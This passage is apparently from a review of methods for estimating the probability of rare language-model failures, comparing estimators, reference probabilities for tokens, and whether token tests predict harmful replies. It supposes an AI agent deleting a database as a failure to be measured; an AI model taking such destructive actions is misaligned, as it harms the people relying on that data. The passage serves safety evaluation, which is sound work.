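The researchers also looked for a way to choose a ruler without knowing the truth. A measure of how far normal cases spread into the failure region ranked six families of rulers in roughly the order of their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.83. They compared 14 such measures, so this result could be partly luck, and they describe the evidence as preliminary.

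### Comparing two estimators

If no reference exists, a researcher can apply two different estimators to the same failure. A large disagreement shows that at least one is wrong, but agreement is harder to interpret. For example, Yang and colleagues estimated the probability that "atten" would appear in ten tokens from GPT-2 Small, using both their trained proposal and the Markov chain sampler from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*.

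| Source | Probability of "atten" |
|---|---|
| Trained proposal | $7.48 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Markov chain sampler | $7.40 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Reference | $1.15 \times 10^{-5}$ |

The estimates are within about 1% of each other, but both are 35% too low. Although this error is small for a rare event, the gap between the estimates greatly understates it.

The close agreement was probably partly luck, because the chain sampler found the token only about nine times. The methods also shared a guiding signal, so they could have neglected some of the same contexts, which can cause much larger errors. In the database example, two proposals that had both learned only the shell command would give estimates that agreed to within a few per cent but were both ten times too low.

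Agreement between two estimators is weaker evidence that they are right the more often they miss the same thing. Suppose each has a 30% chance of missing the main way a failure happens, and they agree if both find it or both miss it. If their misses are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong falls from 30% to about 16%. If they always miss it together, that chance stays at 30%.

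It therefore helps to use methods that search differently. Weighted Ensemble, the method of Liu and colleagues, samples only from the original model, so its search has none of the gaps that a trained proposal can introduce. But it may keep too few of the unfinished replies that look harmless and later turn into failures. A trained proposal could find some of those, as long as the two methods don't use the same score to identify beginnings likely to lead to failure.

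Pairing methods that err in opposite directions would also be useful. For example, QLD tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest tokens, while an input search often returns zero. The true probability would often lie between the two estimates, but the range could be too wide to be useful. Parulekar and Liu identified these tendencies using reference probabilities for small models, and nobody has shown that they hold for harmful replies from large ones.

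If two unbiased estimates of a failure's probability differ widely, the higher one usually deserves more weight, because such estimates are rarely far too high but can be far too low almost every time. So if one method gives $10^{-6}$ and the other gives $10^{-8}$, the first estimate is a reason to doubt the second.

### Do results on tokens carry over?

Yang and colleagues argue for testing on tokens. Without a trustworthy reference, readers cannot tell whether a very small reported probability is wrong by several orders of magnitude. Testing on tokens reveals such errors at probabilities down to about $10^{-9}$, while still requiring a proposal to cover many different texts. Without the references, the chain sampler's failure to find the rarer tokens might have suggested that they were even rarer than they are.

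The case against relying on token tests is that they differ from the failures developers need to assess. A token has no meaning apart from its context, and Yang and colleagues' longest outputs were 50 tokens, while an agent may take hundreds of steps. Their search also had an unusually good guiding signal. Estimating the risk of dangerous advice requires deciding what counts as dangerous and finding a signal that covers all of it. Token tests omit both steps, which are among the most likely to go wrong. Angell and colleagues included both by estimating judged harm directly, and they could check their results where harmful replies were common enough to count.

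Token tests are probably better at exposing bad methods than at certifying good ones, because a method that misses important contexts when it has an ideal signal is unlikely to do better with a poor one. An exception is Angell and colleagues' method, which needs examples of the behaviour to find a steering direction. Yang and colleagues left it out of their comparison for that reason. It could fail on a token that nobody has seen the model produce and still work well for harmful replies, which are easy to get from a less cautious model.

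The evidence so far gives some support to sceptics of token tests. When Xun and colleagues tested steering on text patterns, the type of behaviour mattered more than its rarity, so success on a token with probability $10^{-5}$ may be weak evidence about other equally rare behaviours. The digit ruler's failure on unsafe replies also shows that a component chosen on an easy problem can do badly on a harder one. Neither result comes from a direct comparison of tokens with realistic failures.

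Such a comparison is feasible because Xun and colleagues have already counted several behaviours in a billion replies from a small model. Researchers could choose tokens with similar probabilities on the same model and prompts, then run the same estimators on both. If the methods that did best on tokens also did best on the behaviours, that would be good evidence for using tokens to choose between methods. If the methods ranked differently on the behaviours, or if methods that were accurate on tokens missed most of the behaviours' probability, the sceptics would be right. Judged harm with a probability around $10^{-4}$ would be a harder test, but a reference with a 10% error would require about a million labelled replies per request.

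Those who prefer realistic failures could support their case by publishing estimates before anyone counts the failures. A developer could choose 100 agent tasks, estimate the probability of a deleted database in each, and publish the estimates together with the program that detects deletions. If the estimates averaged $10^{-5}$, 100,000 runs of each task should produce about 100 deletions in total. A count near 100 would show that the estimates were right on average for a failure that matters. If there were 1,000 deletions, the estimates would be about ten times too low overall, and the developer could use the logs to find which ways of deleting the data the estimator had missed.
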